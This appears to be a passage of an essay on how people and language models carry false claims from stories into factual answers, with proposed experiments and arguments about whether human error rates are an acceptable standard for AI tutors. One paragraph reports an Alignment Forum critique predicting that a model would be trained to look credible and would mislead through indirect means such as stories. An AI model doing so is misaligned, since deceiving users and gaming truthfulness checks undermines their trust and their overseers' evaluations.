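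Another test of false memory gave people and models a list of related words. People later falsely recognized a related word that wasn't on the list 76.5% of the time, and models did so 45.1% of the time. Warning them about such words reduced these errors by about five percentage points in both groups. How similar people and models look therefore depends on whether we compare the effect of the warning or their error rates.

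The models' stated confidence was also less informative than people's. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 71% of the time for people and about 57% for the models, counting ties as half. But the probabilities that the models assigned to the possible answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's confidence did. A model that confidently repeats a story's error might likewise have assigned it a low probability.

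The two studies have opposite strengths. Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and models the same questions, whereas some of the gaps Hou and colleagues found may come from converting the tasks to text. But Hou and colleagues looked at several kinds of response on each task, so they could detect differences that a single score would have hidden.

The studies support only the claim that some models share detailed patterns of error with people on some tasks, and that in at least one model those patterns depend on content-sensitive components. Even if people and models used the same process to reason about soup, that wouldn't show that they use the same process to remember a false capital.

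### Why a mismatch can mislead too

A difference in scores doesn't prove a difference in mechanism either. Like Firestone, Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating every failure as a lack of ability, a mistake they call *auxiliary oversight*. In one example, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

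Interference inside a model can also hide an ability. Researchers trained a small network to do a form of addition and found that it had developed a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier kept causing errors until further training removed them. A model might similarly have a working method for keeping a story's claims separate from facts, but still give the story's answer because another process overrides that method. Its leakage rate alone wouldn't show whether it had the method.

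Millière and Rathkopf also criticize *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that an ability is genuine only if it works as it does in people. A network that adds numbers by a general method people don't use can still add. A model that reliably keeps fiction and fact apart would also deserve credit for that ability, even if it relied on rereading a label in its prompt and had nothing like human memory for sources.

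They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since we know those best, but they treat them only as a template for the search. The same caution applies to errors. If people make the same mistake as a model, that may be a good reason to look for the same cause in the model, but researchers should be willing to find a different one.

### Interventions that could tell them apart

A useful intervention changes one supposed cause of leakage in both people and models and keeps everything else the same. The expected results must also differ depending on whether people and models share a cause or only behave alike.

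To test the adaptive account, researchers could give people and models a series of short stories and tell them after each one which of its claims were true. Most of the claims would be true for half of the participants and false for the other half. Everyone would then read the same new story and take a quiz. If people and models both learn to accept claims because most claims are true, both should show less leakage after the mostly false series.

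For models, the researchers should also train copies of a small model on equally self-consistent stories, varying how often other documents contradict those stories. If contradiction had little effect and the model still carried the stories' claims into factual answers, its default acceptance of claims would depend on texts being self-consistent rather than true. That would be a different cause from the one Marsh, Cantor and Brashier propose for people.

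A test of fluency should vary how easy a claim is to process without repeating the claim. Researchers could word each claim in two ways that mean the same thing but differ in ease. They could measure ease by reading time for people and by the probability assigned to each wording for the model. If ease causes belief in both, people should give higher truth ratings to the wording they read faster, and the model should give higher ratings to the wording with the higher probability, even when these are different wordings.

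Source monitoring predicts that restoring a lost source will reduce leakage. Researchers could test this by reminding readers, just before a question, which story mentioned the topic. For a model with a memory store, they could add the story's title to the stored note. If the whole story is in the model's prompt, the source was never lost, so any improvement from a reminder would need another explanation. For example, the reminder might clarify whether the question is about the story or the real world.

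In the most demanding test, researchers would first look for components of a model whose removal stops it from giving "St Petersburg" as the real capital, but leaves it able to name the capital in the story. They would also have to check that removing them left the model's general knowledge intact. They could then use the activity of those components to predict which claims in a new set of stories would mislead people, and publish the predictions before testing anyone.

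The predictions would need to be more accurate than predictions based on simple measures of how plausible each claim is and how well people know the truth. If they were, researchers could work out what kind of claim activates the components, rewrite some of the stories to include less of it, and see whether people's leakage fell along with the model's. If only the model's leakage fell, its errors would probably have a cause that people don't share.

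## Whether human error sets an acceptable standard for models

Suppose a language model repeated false claims from stories as often as people do, and for the same reasons. A school considering a tutoring program built on the model would still have to decide whether that rate was good enough. Anyone who says it must be good enough because people make the same mistakes is assuming that we have good reasons to accept the human rate and that those reasons also apply to a model.

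Most people have probably never heard that fiction misleads them in this way, so they haven't decided to accept these errors, but they could give reasons to tolerate them. If a friend thinks St Petersburg is the capital of Russia because she read it in a novel, her mistake reaches only a few people, and she may no longer have the book to check. Nobody has an easy way to prevent such mistakes, since warnings and most other remedies failed with readers. She has also learned many true things from novels. Whether we should be as lenient with a model depends on how closely its situation resembles hers.

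### The double standard

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that some critics of deep neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, compare them with an idealized human being. These critics complain that the networks need too much data, mislabel doctored images, can't explain their decisions and exploit loopholes in the way designers reward them. Buckner answers that people have much the same faults.

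Buckner suggests that a baby who seems to learn about a new toy from a single example might, on a fair count, have had tens of thousands. Human vision handles about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes of play already gives the baby at least 6,000 views of the toy, and the brain replays experiences during sleep.

His reply about explanations is more relevant to leakage. In experiments on *choice blindness*, people choose an option, and the experimenter then distracts them and gives them a different one. When asked why they chose it, most people readily explain, often without noticing the switch. Similarly, readers in the story experiments tended to think they had already known what a story had just told them, so being able to ask a friend where she learned something may be a weak reason to trust her over a chatbot.

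A critic who rejects a model for repeating one error from a story, but relies on a human assistant who would have repeated three, should therefore explain why. Buckner writes that there may be good reasons to demand more of deep learning systems than of people, but he sets them aside because he is only considering fair comparisons. He also leaves language out of the article. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the point about fair comparison to language models, but it too is about what models can do, not how many errors we should accept.

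### What a reader gains from believing stories

A better reason for leniency is that readers also learn true facts from stories. In the first experiment by Houghton and colleagues, readers who saw a true fact in a story gave the correct answer about 21 percentage points more often and the false answer one point less often. Readers who saw a false claim gave the false answer about 32 points more often and the correct answer nine points less often. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, these readers gain overall when more than about 65% of a story's factual references are true. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 91%. Many realistic novels may well pass the first threshold, and some would pass the second.

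A model that learned nothing from fiction would lose knowledge, as a person would. Novels describe how people cooked, courted and traveled in particular times and places, sometimes in more detail than reference books do. The model would lose much less knowledge about capital cities, because its training text contains plenty of atlases and encyclopedias. This argument therefore justifies some leakage from fiction on obscure facts, but very little on well-known ones.

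The argument also applies only to learning during training. When a user invents a story in a conversation, the model can keep what it already knows without believing any of the story. It can follow the story's premise while the user is writing and still answer "Moscow" when asked for the real capital of Russia.

### One mistake and many users

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) argues that AI systems should meet higher standards of truthfulness than people do, partly because a single system can make statements to a huge number of people.

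A second opinion is also less useful when many people use the same model. If you ask eleven friends a question and each has an independent 30% chance of giving the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong only about 8% of the time. If you instead ask one model eleven times, and its weights hold the wrong answer to 30% of such questions, it will usually repeat itself, so the majority of its answers will still be wrong about 30% of the time. People aren't fully independent either, because a bestseller can mislead a million readers in the same way. But they don't all read the same books, whereas everyone who uses the same version of a model gets answers from the same weights.

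This argument is weaker when the false claim comes from one user's story in the context window, because the wrong answer stays in that conversation. A million users with different stories could still receive many wrong answers, but they wouldn't all end up with the same false belief.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies. They expect such answers to make knowledge gradually worse and more uniform, and they propose a legal duty on the companies that provide models. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this duty would include openness about training data and a model's limits, with fact checking and confidence scores built into its output. The proposal doesn't depend on models being less accurate than people, because a model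 could make fewer mistakes than the average person and still do more damage if millions of users relied on it and few checked its answers.

### Excuses that a model doesn't have

Unlike a student taking the quiz, a model with the story in its context window can reread it. If both answer "St Petersburg", the model's mistake is less excusable because it had access to the information needed to avoid it. A model that learned the claim in training can't reread the novel, but it can look up the capital if it has a search tool.

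Developers can also correct models in ways that are impossible with human readers. They can test a new version on thousands of stories before releasing it, find which kinds of fictional claim it treats as fact, train it further and test it again. Evans and colleagues argue that higher standards are more feasible for AI systems than for people, and that checking may be cheaper. Having many users makes a model's errors more harmful, but it also makes corrections more valuable because each one reaches every user.

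Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce false statements in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, have decreased in the most advanced systems. It still describes untrue statements from AI as a direct harm and a risk to education and public knowledge. But a general decline doesn't show that leakage from fiction has fallen at the same pace. Developers would also have to show that reducing leakage hadn't increased reverse intrusion.

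### The standard in *Truthful AI*

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) explains that Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it accurately reports its own internal representations, and truthful if it accurately reports the state of the world. They consider truthfulness more important for AI. A model that learned the wrong capital for a country from a novel and sincerely repeats it is honest but not truthful.

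"Truthful AI" proposes that a system should avoid "negligently" making statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false", rather than avoid every false statement. It judges negligence partly by comparison with other AI systems and partly by what information the system could easily have used. If comparable models repeat 1% of a story's errors and a new one repeats 20%, the new model looks negligent, even though people repeat about 30%. A model that repeats an error from a story it can still read would probably also fail the second test, because it could easily have checked where the claim came from.

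The standard allows fiction. If the user and the model have agreed to write a story, that agreement works as a caveat on what the model writes, so "The Tsar returned to the capital, St Petersburg" isn't a false statement about Russia. But the caveat covers only the story, and premise leakage happens when a model carries a claim outside it. The hard cases are those where neither the user nor the model has marked where the story ends.

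At least one developer, Anthropic, already asks its models for more than ordinary human conduct. In a passage of *Claude's Constitution* reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say Claude should hold standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in many accounts of human ethics, and should not tell even white lies about liking a gift. They argue, much as in the argument from scale, that Claude's position and influence differ from any person's. But the passage is about honesty and sets no permissible rate of factual error, so a model could meet its standards and still mix up fictional and factual premises.

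*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique of the proposal on the Alignment Forum, argues that such a standard probably wouldn't help. Evaluators can't measure truth directly, only whether statements look credible to them, so developers will train models to look credible. The critique also predicts that a system with something to gain from misleading people will switch to methods the standard doesn't cover, such as telling a story with a misleading message. It compares this to a chess program that is forbidden to give checkmate with its queen but will still beat an ordinary player in some other way.

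Leakage is usually an accident, so the worry about manipulation matters less here than the point about measurement. A model might correctly answer every direct question about the capital of Russia and still plan a trip that sends the user to St Petersburg to visit the Kremlin. If she had stopped checking because the model was certified, she could be worse off than with an uncertified model she distrusted. The author considers too much trust more dangerous than too little, because economic pressure will reduce unreasonable distrust but may not correct excessive trust.

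Readers of the proposal also argued about who would judge the models. In the *Truthful AI* discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter feared that official bodies would certify models for repeating a party line. In the Alignment Forum discussion, someone replied that people could opt in to a standard and choose between competing evaluators. Simple facts such as the capital of Russia don't need a committee to settle them, but the objection has some force for alternative histories, because they often start from events whose real causes are disputed.

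### Which people a model should match

The human error rate also depends on which people are measured. The story experiments mostly tested students answering from memory, roughly as a casual reader would. A careful reader looks up a fact before passing it on, and a professional fact checker traces each claim to a reliable source. A model can make fewer errors than one of these groups and far more than another.

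A school might provide a language model as a tutor for history homework. A student asks it to help her write an alternative history in which the Bolshevik government stays in Petrograd (now St Petersburg). In reality, the government moved to Moscow in March 1918. When they have finished, she writes, "Now make me a timeline of 1917 to 1924 to revise from. My exam is on Friday." In some such sessions, the model's timeline still has the government in Petrograd.

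Suppose the tutor has a leakage score of 4% on such requests. This figure and the table's figures for the careful reader and the fact checker are invented. The casual reader's figure comes from the open quizzes, and the comparison does not adjust for differences in test conditions.

| Reference group | How the person would make the timeline | Leakage score | Verdict on the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
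| Casual reader | From memory, soon after reading the story | About 30% | Passes easily |
| Careful reader | With a textbook open, checking doubtful dates | 5% | Just passes |
| Professional fact checker | By tracing every entry to a reliable source | 0.5% | Fails, with eight times the rate |

Real figures for the last two groups would require experiments. The nearest evidence is that false claims did little or no harm to students who corrected a story as they read it, though those students relied on their own knowledge and had no sources to consult. Fact checkers can also make mistakes. Evans and colleagues note that even trained experts make them in court, and comparing the tutor with an imaginary perfect checker would repeat the error that Buckner describes.

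The right group of people to compare the tutor with depends on what the student would otherwise have used and what the school has told her to expect. If she were chatting with the tutor about her story for fun, the casual reader might be a fair comparison. For exam revision, she would otherwise have used a textbook or asked a teacher, so the tutor should do at least as well as a careful reader. If the school printed the timeline and gave it to every student in the year, the fact checker would be the better standard. The tutor doesn't have to correct her while they are writing the story, because the stricter standard applies only once she asks for the timeline.

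Whether the tutor is good enough depends on which mistakes it makes, as well as how often it makes them. Suppose the student would get 30% of the entries wrong by herself, and the tutor gets 4% wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1.2% of the entries, and she has a chance of noticing the tutor's other mistakes. If the tutor is wrong only where she would be, she won't notice any of its mistakes.
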